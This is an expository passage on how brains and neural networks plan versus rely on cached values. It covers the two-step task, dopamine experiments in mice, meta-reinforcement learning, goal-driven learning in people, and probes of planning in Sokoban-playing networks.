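A maze offers few choices that can distinguish planning from caching, because once a rat has met the barrier a few times, its cached values favour the detour too. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task in which almost every trial can distinguish the two, because the rewards keep changing. Many laboratories have since used this two-step task, and some of their results have raised doubts about what it measures.

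Seventeen volunteers did the task in a brain scanner. On each trial they chose between two boxes, A and B, and the box led to one of two screens, here called pink and blue. Box A led to pink on 70 per cent of trials and to blue on the rest, while box B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, and each option paid money with its own probability, which drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent. The volunteers knew that each box led mainly to one screen and that this would never change, but they had to learn which screen that was for each box and keep track of which options were paying well.

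### Winning by the rare route

Suppose the best option on each screen has a value of 0.5, so both boxes are also worth 0.5. A participant picks box A, reaches the blue screen by the rare route, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the blue screen rises to 0.75.

A learner that caches values gives the credit to the box that came before the win. Box A rises to 0.75, box B stays at 0.5, and the learner picks A again. A planner works out each box's value from where it leads:

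A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B, because B is the usual way to the blue screen. The same reasoning gives a prediction for every kind of trial:

| Last trial | Cached values favour | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, win | Repeating | Repeating |
| Rare route, win | Repeating | Switching |
| Common route, no win | Switching | Switching |
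| Rare route, no win | Switching | Repeating |

The cached learner can credit box A immediately only if it keeps a trace of its first choice. Otherwise, it passes value back one step per trial, as in the lever example. Daw and colleagues allowed for any mixture of the two methods, and the typical volunteer fell about halfway between them.

The volunteers' choices showed signs of both caching and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of this effect depended on the route. Ten of the 17 showed the planner's dependence on the route, and seven of those ten also showed the cached learner's general tendency to repeat after a win. When the researchers fitted a weighted average of cached and planned values to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent for cached values and 39 per cent for planned ones.

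### Planned values in the striatum

If reward prediction errors in the striatum belong to a separate model-free system, they should depend only on cached values. Suppose the person in the example now picks box B and reaches the blue screen. The error is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 relative to B's cached value, but only 0.75 − 0.675 = 0.075 relative to its planned value, because a planner already expected to do well.

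A mixture of these two errors fitted the signal in the ventral striatum better than the cached error alone did. People whose choices showed more planning also had more of the planned error in the signal. But a scanner measures blood flow, and the researchers point out that blood flow in the striatum reflects input from the cortex and local activity as well as dopamine. The cached part of the signal could have come from dopamine and the planned part from something else.

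It is also odd that planned values produce reward prediction errors, since a planner doesn't need them. It has to learn where each box leads and how much reward each option gives, and it can learn both without an error about total future reward. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain uses these errors to train a model-free policy, which would gradually learn the planner's choices. The proposal that planned values produce dopamine ramps in mazes relies on much the same idea.

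### Planning with a mistaken model

The weight of 61 per cent on cached values may overstate how much people rely on them. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave people more detailed instructions and found that their choices became mainly model-based, with little if any simple model-free influence. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, had presented the task to 21 people as a story about magic carpets and to 24 others as a story about spaceships, both of which explained the rare routes. The two researchers suspect that many people in the usual version do plan, but with a wrong idea of how the task works.

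A planner with mistaken beliefs about the task can easily look model-free. Suppose somebody takes each surprise as a sign that the boxes have changed, and landing on blue raises their estimate of the chance that A leads to blue from 30 to 86 per cent. Box A is then worth 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.75 = 0.715, which beats box B at 0.675. They pick A again, as someone relying on cached values would, even though they looked ahead. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated planners that revised their beliefs about the routes this readily. Winning affected these planners' next choice much more than the interaction between winning and route did.

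People also have little to gain from planning in the original task. In the same simulations, a planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple cached learner on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random. Someone who understood the task perfectly might therefore reasonably choose not to plan. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage task to test whether people can learn to adjust their strategy to the demands of the environment, and concluded that these demands guide the balance between planning and caching.

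### Habits that pass for plans

Researchers who work with animals have made planning more rewarding by making the task more predictable. In a simplified version that Akam and colleagues studied, the common route has a probability of 80 per cent and each screen has one option. One screen gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the planner is rewarded 64.9 per cent of the time and the simple cached learner 59.4 per cent.

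But in this version, a model-free learner can also do well by habit if it treats the result of the last trial as part of its present situation. It then distinguishes four situations: a win at pink, a win at blue, a loss at pink and a loss at blue. After a win at blue, and given only that result, the chance that blue is the rich screen is 80 per cent. Choosing box B will therefore win about 61 per cent of the time, and choosing A about 39 per cent. The learner can acquire these two values from ordinary reward prediction errors, and they remain correct after the screens swap.

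The learner ends up with four fixed responses. It picks B after a win at blue or a loss at pink, and A after a win at pink or a loss at blue. These match the planner's choices in every row of the table, although the learner never computes where either box leads.

This habit can be distinguished from planning because it depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's values build up over several. A more sophisticated learner doesn't differ from a planner in this way. It keeps a running estimate of which screen is the rich one, based on where it has recently won and lost, and has a fixed habit for each case. Researchers call this inferring a hidden state, because nothing on the screen shows which state the world is in. In the simulations, this learner won as often as the planner and made very similar choices. Fitting models to 100,000 simulated trials could distinguish the two, but experiments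 usually produce far less data.

The route can also seem to influence the next choice of a learner that ignores routes. When a cached learner strongly prefers the correct box, it wins more often by the common route and is also likely to repeat its choice whatever the route. Experimenters can correct for this in their analysis by accounting for whether the choice was correct at the time.

Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain most of the results with people, who do only about 200 trials and have the task explained to them. Animals practise for thousands of trials, so they have plenty of time to discover the pattern. One remedy is to swap the routes as well as the rewards, so that a win at blue no longer indicates which box to choose. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version with such swaps.

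The clever habits also show that much can depend on how a learner describes its situation. Only the list of situations changes, not the rule for learning values. But something has to supply the right list, and knowing that one hidden fact governs both screens is a kind of world model, even if it doesn't predict what an action will lead to.

### Rewards as news in the brains of mice

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, found evidence that mice do infer the hidden state. Eighteen mice chose between a left and a right port, which led to an upper or a lower port where they might get a reward. Each choice led to one of these ports 80 per cent of the time (the common route) and to the other 20 per cent of the time (the rare route). Over about 181,000 trials, a reward after the common route made the mice more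 likely to repeat their choice, and a reward after the rare route made them more likely to switch. When they got no reward, the route made little difference to their next choice.

The mice's choices could not distinguish planning from a habit based on the hidden state, but their dopamine responses could. A standard planner learns the values of the two reward ports separately, so a reward at the upper port doesn't change its estimate for the lower one. A mouse that knows only one port is rich at a time should expect less from the lower port after a reward at the upper one. The dopamine response fit this second pattern, as it was smaller when the mice reached the lower port just after a reward at the upper one. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024) also reports dopamine signals shaped by such inferences, in mice choosing between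 two options.

The researchers then used light to activate dopamine neurons in other mice. Activating them just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice. Activating them when the mice learned whether they had won didn't affect the next choice, even though rewards normally cause the largest dopamine response then. The stimulation was strong enough that the same mice would poke a port just to receive it. Suppressing the neurons at the outcome didn't change the next choice either.

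A simulated network suggests why. One part, representing the frontal cortex, learned to predict what the mouse would observe next. To do that well, it had to keep track of which port was rich. Another part, representing the basal ganglia (the striatum and connected structures), used reward prediction errors to learn which action to take. An extra burst of dopamine at the upper port strengthens poking that port when it lights up, which the mouse has just done, but doesn't strengthen going left. The reward itself does affect the next choice between left and right, because it is evidence that the upper port is rich.

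On this account, the mouse gradually learns from reward prediction errors what to do in each hidden state, but those errors don't produce its adjustments from one trial to the next. This is similar to Byrnes's account, in which predicting sensory input builds the world model and reward determines how it is used.

### A network that learns how to learn

In the simulated brain, the part that tracked the rich port learned by predicting observations. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) instead use reward prediction errors to train the whole network, and it still comes to behave like a planner. They present it as a theory of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the connected parts of the striatum and thalamus.

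Their network is recurrent, meaning that its activity at each step depends partly on its activity at the previous step. This lets it retain information without changing its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. At each step it receives the current observation, its last action and its last reward, and it produces a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. An actor-critic method adjusts the weights.

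The simplest demonstration uses two levers that give reward with different probabilities. In each episode, the network gets a new pair of probabilities and has many tries to find the better lever. Because the better lever changes between episodes, the network earns more reward by learning a way to find it, such as trying both levers and then settling on the one that has given more reward. A fixed preference for left or right would not help. After training, the researchers froze the network's weights and gave it new pairs of probabilities. It still tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one.

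With the weights frozen, the network could no longer be learning by the original rule. It was learning through changes in its activity, using a procedure that training had built into the weights. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because one process of reinforcement learning produces another. Two papers had described it in artificial agents two years earlier. *RL^2* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) describes the weights as holding a fast learning algorithm and the activity as holding that algorithm's current state. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) stresses that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the one that trained the weights.

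The fast procedure depends on what the training tasks had in common. When the two levers' chances of paying out always added up to 100 per cent, a failure on the left also suggested that the right was better, and a network trained on such pairs found the better lever sooner. In another task, payoffs were stable in some periods and changed often in others. The network learned faster in the changeable periods, as people do. Its effective learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

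Wang and colleagues also copied a 1949 experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six tries, Harlow replaced both objects. Experienced monkeys needed only one try with a new pair to know which object to choose. The successful networks learned to do the same with pictures they had never seen, though only 14 of the 50 trained networks reached top performance.

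### The planner's pattern with frozen weights

The researchers trained the network on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. One second-stage state gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and these probabilities had a 2.5 per cent chance of swapping at the start of each trial. The common route had a fixed probability of 80 per cent. With its weights frozen, the network then ran for 300 more episodes and showed the planner's pattern: after a rare route, it switched its first choice if it had won and repeated it if it had lost. All eight networks, trained from different random starting points, did this.

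Two kinds of learning took part, and they have little in common:

| | Slow learning | Fast procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights | The activity |
| What drives the change | Reward prediction errors | The latest observation, action and reward, as inputs |
| When it happens | Over thousands of training episodes | From one trial to the next |
| Kind of control | Model-free by design | Looks like planning |

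The network may also explain why the striatum reflects planned values. Its value estimate comes from the same activity that tracks which state is rich, so the errors computed from that estimate also reflect which state is rich. In a trained network, a planner's prediction errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's own errors, and the part of a cached learner's errors that differed from the planner's accounted for almost none. The volunteers in the scanner showed a mixture of the two, so the network was closer to a pure planner than they were, at least by this measure.

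If the theory is right, disrupting dopamine while an animal first learns such a task should prevent the planner's pattern from emerging, and damaging the prefrontal cortex should remove the planned values from the dopamine signal. The results from mice already count against one version of the theory, in which dopamine itself gives the network information about a reward. In that version, stimulating dopamine at the outcome should change the next choice, but it didn't. The network could instead get this information from the taste of the reward or the sound that signaled it.

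### Does the network look ahead?

The two-step task can't show that the network plans, for the reason Akam and colleagues gave. The routes were the same in every training episode, so the weights could have stored a fixed response to each hidden state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and they devised a harder test with 32 places, each with two exits. The connections between places never changed, but the network received a new list of the places' values at the start of each episode. One place was worth 5, ten were worth 1, and the other 21 were worth −1. The network had five steps of computation before it could move, and then five moves.

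Those rewards can be arranged in more than a billion ways, far more than the network could have seen in training, so it couldn't have memorised a response to each. On arrangements it had never seen, it scored close to the best possible. It did better than an agent that always took the shortest path to the largest reward and one that used the successor representation. Its estimate of future reward grew steadily more accurate during the five steps of thinking, though it received no new input from outside.

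This is much better evidence of planning than the two-step pattern. The network combined a map with a new set of rewards and computed something useful before it acted. It had also learned the map from reward prediction errors, since no other signal had taught it what leads to what. But the map was the same throughout, and the network had learned it only because knowing it brought more reward. Tolman's rats, by contrast, learned their way around a maze that contained no food. The researchers accept that brains also learn such structure without reward, and their theory allows for it.

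The test doesn't show how the network reached its answers. The researchers found signs of future actions in its activity during the thinking steps, and they describe the network's method as sophisticated but idiosyncratic. Showing that a network forms a plan and acts on it would require reading the plan from its activity and changing the plan, as others have since tried with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

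### Learning when to stop and think

That test required thinking before acting. In real life thinking takes time, and part of planning well is knowing when it is worth the time. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a network that has to learn when to plan.

The study began with 94 people playing an online game. Each round lasted 20 seconds and took place in a new maze on a four-by-four grid, with a hidden reward. Whenever players found the reward, the game moved them to a random square and they had to find their way back. More returns earned them more money. Players paused longest when far from the reward and before the first move of each return.

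The network played the same game. At every step it could move in one of four directions or think. Reward could reinforce thinking, as it does in language models trained to reason before they answer. When the network thought, it simulated up to eight moves, choosing each as it would in the real maze and predicting where it would end up. It then received the simulated moves as an input, along with whether they had reached the reward. A real move took 400 milliseconds of game time and a bout of thinking took 120, so a bout made up for the time it took if it saved at least 0.3 of a move on average.

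Reward taught the network when to think and what to do with the result. The researchers supplied a good deal more:

- At every step, the network received its own position and the location of all the walls.
- Separate training taught it to predict its next position and the location of the reward. These predictions made up the world model that it used for imagining.
- The researchers built in the procedure for imagining a route, including its maximum length and the form in which the result came back.

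After training on eight million rounds, with its weights frozen, the network chose to think at about 30 per cent of its steps. It did worse when the researchers prevented it from thinking, and also when they shuffled the timing of its bouts of thinking but kept their number the same. The network became more likely to take the first step of an imagined route if that route reached the reward, and less likely if it didn't. Because the weights were frozen, thinking changed the policy only through the network's activity. Jensen and colleagues see this as an alternative to the view that separate cached and planned values compete. In their account, the brain has one policy, which it can act on at once or improve first.

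The network was somewhat more likely to think in positions where people paused for longer. The correlation between a person's thinking time and the network's probability of thinking in the same position was about 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance from the reward. Distance alone predicted people's thinking time better, with a correlation of 0.27.

The hippocampal sequences that may have helped Krausz and colleagues' rats link two paths offer another comparison. In recordings from rats resting in a changing maze, Jensen and colleagues found that these sequences tended to trace paths that avoided the walls and reached the rat's current goal more often than chance. If a path reached the goal, the rat's next move was more likely to match the path's first step. That might only mean that the rat already intended to go that way. However, when a rat produced several paths in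 a row without moving, the later ones reached the goal more often, as expected if each path improved the policy that generated the next. This pattern could also arise if rats stopped imagining paths once one had succeeded, and the recordings can't rule out some effect of this kind.

The network needed millions of rounds to learn that there was a hidden reward worth returning to, whereas people could play properly from the start because they had read the instructions.

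## People pursuing goals and subgoals they have just been given

Someone who reads that a maze contains a hidden reward starts looking for it straight away, even though they have never gained anything from finding it. Values learned from past rewards don't explain this on their own.

Psychologists usually divide rewards into two classes. Primary rewards, such as food and water, meet a bodily need. Secondary rewards, such as money or points in a game, become valuable through association with primary ones. A goal that a person has just been given belongs to neither class, yet people can learn from reaching it.

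### Pictures that count as rewards

*Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2022) compared learning from points with learning from abstract fractal images. Each image was new to the volunteers and became desirable only because the researchers named it as the goal. The volunteers still learned which choices tended to produce the goal images, though less well than they learned from points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine circuits for both kinds of outcome. In one part of the striatum, the prediction error signal for goal images was not statistically significant, but a comparison across the whole brain found no difference between the two conditions.

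The prefrontal cortex seems to help turn the instruction into a reward. The more strongly it responded when a volunteer took in the goal, the more reliable the reward signal was when the goal image appeared. A 2020 preprint of the study also reported that people who learned well from goals did well on a separate test of executive function, the abilities that keep attention and behaviour on a task. The preprint found no such link for learning from points.

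*Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, by Molinaro and Collins, describes a simpler version of the task. Students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, such as vegetables or famous monuments. In some blocks of trials, the right key produced "+1" and a wrong key "+0". In others, each trial began with two fractals labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and the right key produced the goal fractal.

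The same learning rule applies to both kinds of block:

error = r − value of the key

Suppose the value of a key is 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the key produces the goal fractal, r is 1, the error is 0.6 and the key's value rises to 0.7. If it produces the other fractal, r is 0, the error is −0.4 and the value falls to 0.2. If the two labels are swapped before the next trial, each fractal has the opposite effect. The prediction error works as it does for juice or money, but here the instruction and the student's memory of it define what counts as reward.

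| Goal images | Students | Accuracy with points | Accuracy with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same pair throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent. Forgetting which fractal was the goal doesn't seem to explain why students learned less from the fractals than from points. Molinaro and Collins had them press another key whenever they got the desired outcome. They rarely made mistakes, and the difference in their mistakes between the two kinds of block didn't predict the difference in their learning. So a person can know what the goal is, recognise it on reaching it, and still learn less from it than from a point.

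Two other explanations had more support. Most of the gap disappeared when the pair of fractals stayed the same throughout, which made less demand on memory. The students also said that getting points felt more rewarding. But those who had the same goal fractal throughout came to like it more than the nongoal fractal, which suggests that it was slowly becoming a secondary reward.

A student can't learn from past reward which of two new fractals is the goal. The student has to understand the label and remember it. This is true even if, as a sceptic could argue, the fractals were never rewards in their own right, and students used the goal fractal only as a sign that they had done well, which they presumably wanted. Byrnes's view that value attaches to concepts would support the sceptic, since "what I'm supposed to get" could already have value before the fractal appears. *On the origin of the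 reward function* addresses the wider question of how people come to pursue a neutral outcome for its own sake. It identifies two ways, association with an existing reward and imitation of what someone else pursues, and considers verbal instruction as a possible third.

A goal can also reverse the order in which people value things. In most experiments on choice, the aim is to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that best fits the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav sometimes asked people to pick the worst option instead (*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, 2019). Choices and brain activity then depended mainly on how well an option fitted the goal, although the researchers also found separate signals of expected reward. Some of the signals that earlier studies attributed to reward may therefore have reflected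 fit to the goal.

### Turning several goals into one rule

If people have to hold a goal in mind to learn from it, they should learn less when they have more goals. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) proposes that people use working memory, the limited store for information in current use, to hold the goal and compare it with each outcome, and that a match counts as a reward. This works immediately for almost any goal, but it uses memory that people also need for learning what to do.

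Molinaro and Collins also propose that people can reduce this effort when their goals have something in common. If all the goal images are purple, a person can replace the separate images with the rule "purple is good". They call this reward function compression, because the rule is a shorter version of the reward function, which assigns a reward to each outcome. With consistent use, the rule passes into long-term memory and the person applies it automatically.

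In their first experiment, 54 students did the task in blocks with one, two, three or four pairs of fractals. Each trial began by showing the pair that applied, so students never needed to remember more than one pair at a time. But their accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose. They recognised the goals equally well however many pairs there were, and no worse than they recognised points. Molinaro and Collins conclude that students tried to keep track of the whole set of goals although they didn't have to.

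But having more fractals also gives people more to mix up. The second experiment therefore kept the number of images the same and changed only what the goals had in common. Its 51 students saw eight images that varied in shape, colour and fill, four of which were goals. In some blocks, one feature, such as being filled in, was enough to identify a goal. In others, students had to consider all three features, as when the goals were a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle.

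Students learned the keys better when a single feature identified the goals, with accuracy probably 3 to 13 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval). They also recognised the goals better in those blocks, but the advantage in learning remained after a statistical correction for recognition mistakes. Their response time to a goal fell from 422 milliseconds in the earlier blocks to 316 in the later ones, and it fell more where there was a simple rule.

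Ordinary reward learning could explain these results if a goal image gained a little cached value each time it appeared, until it worked like a point. Students should then learn better from images they see more often, but another experiment found no such benefit. The set of goals in that experiment was too large for working memory, however, and Molinaro and Collins accept that repetition probably helps when the set is small. A further experiment made some images goals on one trial and nongoals on another. This impaired learning, so students weren't just reading each new label and applying it without difficulty.

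The account is incomplete because Molinaro and Collins don't model how a person finds the rule. The finding that students who recognised goals faster also learned better is only a correlation. Learning might have led the students to expect the goals and so recognise them faster.

Compression also complicates the idea of knowing one's goal. Molinaro and Collins compare it with value capture, a term from philosophy for pursuing a simple measure at the expense of the richer values it stood for. Someone who wants to be healthy might adopt the rule of walking 10,000 steps a day, and then walk on an injured foot to reach that number. They could say exactly what they were aiming for, but the rule would leave out their reason for adopting it, which was to be healthy.

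### A delivery that gets no closer

Many of the goals people adopt are subgoals. In a delivery game, picking up the package is no use in itself, but the player has to do it to make the delivery. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, a group of methods from computer science, extends prediction errors to subgoals. The agent can choose a whole subroutine, such as "fetch the package", as if it were a single action. Reaching the subgoal then counts as a pseudo-reward, an internal reward that trains only that subroutine. The agent's usual values still depend on the real reward at the end of the task.

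*A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) looked for pseudo-reward errors in people. Volunteers used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then to a house. On some trials the package jumped to a new place. The jump could change the distance to the package, the total distance to the house by way of the package, or neither.

In their simulation, reaching the house was worth 1, so the value of being some number of steps away was 0.9 multiplied by itself that many times. The subroutine had a value of the same form, based on the distance to the package. Each step therefore produced two errors:

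ordinary error = 0.9 × value of new distance to house − value of old distance to house

subgoal error = 0.9 × value of new distance to package − value of old distance to package

Suppose the truck is 5 steps from the package and 9 from the house. After its next step it should be 4 and 8 away, in which case both errors are zero. The table shows what happens if the package jumps during that step.

| Jump | Steps to package | Steps to house | Ordinary error | Subgoal error |
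|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 10 | −0.07 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.14 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 0 | −0.11 |
| E | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Jumps C and D are the useful ones because they don't change how long the delivery will take, so a learner without subgoals should be indifferent to them.

The volunteers' brains did respond to these jumps. Nine people played while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Compared with jump E, jump D produced a dip in voltage similar to the dip that usually follows bad news about reward. In a scanner study with 30 people, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the frontal lobes, increased with the size of the predicted subgoal error after jump D. Another 14 people saw the package jump closer, as in C. Activity in their right nucleus accumbens increased with the size of the positive subgoal error, but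 the left nucleus accumbens showed no significant effect.

These results would have a simpler explanation if people enjoyed picking up packages, because a package would then be an ordinary reward that they were pleased to reach sooner. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested this by offering 22 other people a choice between two packages on each delivery. People who valued the pickup itself should have favoured the nearer package. The total distance to the house strongly influenced their choices, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect, even when the two total distances were similar.

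The package therefore behaves like a true subgoal, because its nearness matters to people already on their way to it but not to people deciding which package to deliver. The rat's food tray, by contrast, had a stored value that would have influenced any such choice.

The evidence for subgoal errors in the striatum is mixed. Mas-Herrero (2019) cites two early scanning studies that found them in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, but notes that a later study by Ribas-Fernandes's group did not. The original experiments also did not show that dopamine carries the signal. If dopamine carried both subgoal errors and reward errors, the brain would need some way to tell them apart, or a negative error about the package would lower the value of the whole delivery. The volunteers already knew how to play, so the experiments measured errors without showing that anyone learned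 from them.

The theory also explains little about where subgoals come from. In the game, the rules made the package an obvious subgoal. Mas-Herrero points out that hierarchical learning is faster than ordinary learning mainly when the agent already has subgoals that suit the task. A driver whose subgoal was to visit every corner of the screen would also get pseudo-rewards, but would deliver fewer packages.

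### Habits of choosing a goal

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to choose their own goals. There are far too many possible goals for them to work out the consequences of each one by planning. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris propose that people use cached values to select a goal and then plan how to reach it. Someone arriving at work might decide out of habit to get coffee, find the machine broken, and plan a route to the café across the road.

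An experimenter can distinguish this from both ordinary habit and full planning. Suppose buttons 1 and 2 usually lead to a blue room and buttons 3 and 4 to a red one, but every button has the same small chance of leading to a green room. A woman aims for the blue room and presses button 1, but ends up in the green room and wins money there. Next time, only buttons 2 and 3 are available.

- If she has a habit of pressing particular buttons, the win has strengthened only button 1, so it doesn't help her choose.
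- If she plans everything, she knows that the green room is equally likely from either button, so the win gives her no reason to prefer one.
- If the win has strengthened her habit of aiming for the blue room, she works out that button 2 leads there and presses it.

Cushman and Morris found that people spontaneously choose goals by habit in a multi-step task. The woman in the example is pursuing a goal, because she knows she wants to reach the blue room and can use that knowledge to choose a button she has never pressed. But she has no good reason for wanting to go there, since the money was in the green room. So a person can know her goal without knowing why she has it, and a cached value can't supply the reason.

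The proposal depends on people having model-free habits. Some researchers think habits are instead fixed sequences of actions, which a planner selects as a unit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports two experiments designed to distinguish between these accounts, and presents evidence that people use both cached values and planned sequences.

*Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* attributes to William James the opposite division of labour, in which people deliberate only now and then, mostly to choose which habit to start. The two views are compatible, because a goal can come in the middle of a chain of decisions. Out of habit, someone might decide to get coffee, then plan which café to go to, and then walk across the road by habit.

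A habit can also be a response to a goal. In a simulation described in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, a model-free component received the current situation and goal, and proposed a plan. With ten situations and four goals, it slowly learned to choose suitable plans more often than chance. A system like this can change its behaviour as soon as someone gives it a different goal, if it has already practised enough with that goal.

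### Different values before and after committing to a goal

In the delivery game, the distance to the package seemed to matter only once someone had set off. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) base a theory of motivation on a similar difference. They think the brain is always either selecting a goal or pursuing one, and that it values things differently in each state.

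People weigh a goal's costs and benefits carefully when selecting it, and they are hard to satisfy. Once they are pursuing the goal, progress towards it largely determines what they value. Each bit of progress releases dopamine and reinforces the actions that produced it. O'Reilly and colleagues use this to explain why people play solitaire for hours on aeroplanes, although few would choose to spend an afternoon sorting pictures of cards. It also explains why people who choose a film carefully rarely walk out when it is bad.

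The change makes sense if constant second thoughts would stop people from finishing anything. But a long period without progress is unpleasant and leads people to reconsider their commitment, usually by changing the plan before they give up the goal. They also remember how much effort a task took, even if they didn't mind the effort at the time. That memory counts against the task when they next choose a goal, which is how O'Reilly and colleagues explain procrastination.

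The cake ordered for Friday is a problem for this account too. O'Reilly and colleagues answer that active goals rarely extend more than a few hours or days ahead. A more distant goal stays in the background and has to produce nearer ones, such as phoning the bakery this afternoon. But something other than progress must preserve the distant goal in the meantime and bring it back at the right moment.

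They also argue that people mostly plan backwards, from the goal to an action that would bring it about. This is easier to compute than working forwards from every possible action. A traveller who has to be at the airport by noon doesn't consider everything that could follow from leaving the house. On this view, reward prediction plays a large role in choosing goals and persisting with them, but the brain needs a goal before it can measure progress.

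The 2014 paper supports its framework with a computer model and a wide range of earlier findings, but its starting questions came from O'Reilly's life, such as why his children got so absorbed in Lego. O'Reilly still distinguished the two ways of valuing goals in a 2020 article. The delivery experiments fit the distinction well, but the researchers recorded brain activity in different people from those who chose between packages, so the experiments did not show the change within one person.

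For O'Reilly and colleagues, a goal combines an outcome that matters emotionally, a way of perceiving progress and a plan of action, and most goals may be unconscious. They identify a goal by the satisfaction people feel when they reach it, their frustration when something blocks it and their disappointment when they abandon it. By that standard, a man might not realize he had been hoping for a promotion until a colleague got it. The students who learned from fractals, by contrast, could have named their goal before every trial, because they had just read its label.

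## A Sokoban network that plans without being given a model

Unlike the students, a network that outputs only its next move cannot report a goal or a plan. Researchers studying networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban have therefore looked for plans in the networks' activity and tried to change those plans. These networks learn entirely from reward and receive no model of the game.

### A puzzle with no way back

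In Sokoban, a player walks through a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. Stepping into a box's square moves the box one square further in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. Other mistakes are harder to foresee. Suppose a target lies at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the first target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable.

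In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes and four targets. The networks received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box they pushed onto a target, and lost 1 for each box they pushed off a target and 0.01 for every step. The researchers then tested the networks on levels they had never seen, where a look-up table of cached values would have been useless.

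Their most reliable network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Researchers call each run a tick. The layers are recurrent, so activity carries over between ticks and between moves. Each layer's activity consists of 32 numbers for every square of the board. At each tick, the network updates a square's numbers using the numbers for the squares around it and a summary of the whole board. The update rule is the same for every square.

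Unlike Jensen and colleagues' maze network, which had a built-in way of simulating routes, the Sokoban network has no component that predicts the next board and no procedure for trying out moves before making them. It learned through an actor-critic method, using only the rewards from its own play.

After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99 per cent of the new levels. Among several rival networks designed to imitate a planning procedure, the best solved 84 per cent.

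Guez and colleagues also made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The wait gave the networks no new information about the level, but they then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. Waiting would not improve a stored response to the opening position, so the networks were apparently computing something useful during the delay.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, and this was one of the signs they looked for. But behaviour can mislead, as the two tic-tac-toe players showed. A network might use the extra time to apply a complicated set of rules of thumb rather than to plan.

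### Arrows on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They set three conditions for it to count as planning:

- It forms plans, which they define as sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates the plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

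Many definitions of planning in reinforcement learning also require an explicit world model, which excludes every model-free agent. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent somehow predicts the outcomes of its actions.

The researchers guessed that the plan would be a map. For each square, the network might represent the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never". Looking at the board isn't enough to check these values, because they depend on what the agent does later.

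To find out whether the network represented them, Bush and colleagues used linear probes. A probe takes the 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square, computes a weighted sum of them for each of the five possible answers, using separate weights for each, and picks the answer with the highest total. The researchers fit the weights to examples from the network's past play. With only 160 weights and a view of one square, a probe is far too simple to work out a route, so if its answers are right, the network has probably worked out the route already.

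The probes did far better than similar probes given the picture of the board instead of the network's activity. Giving a probe the activity for the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the network keeps the information about each square in the activity for that square. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from particular boxes to particular targets.

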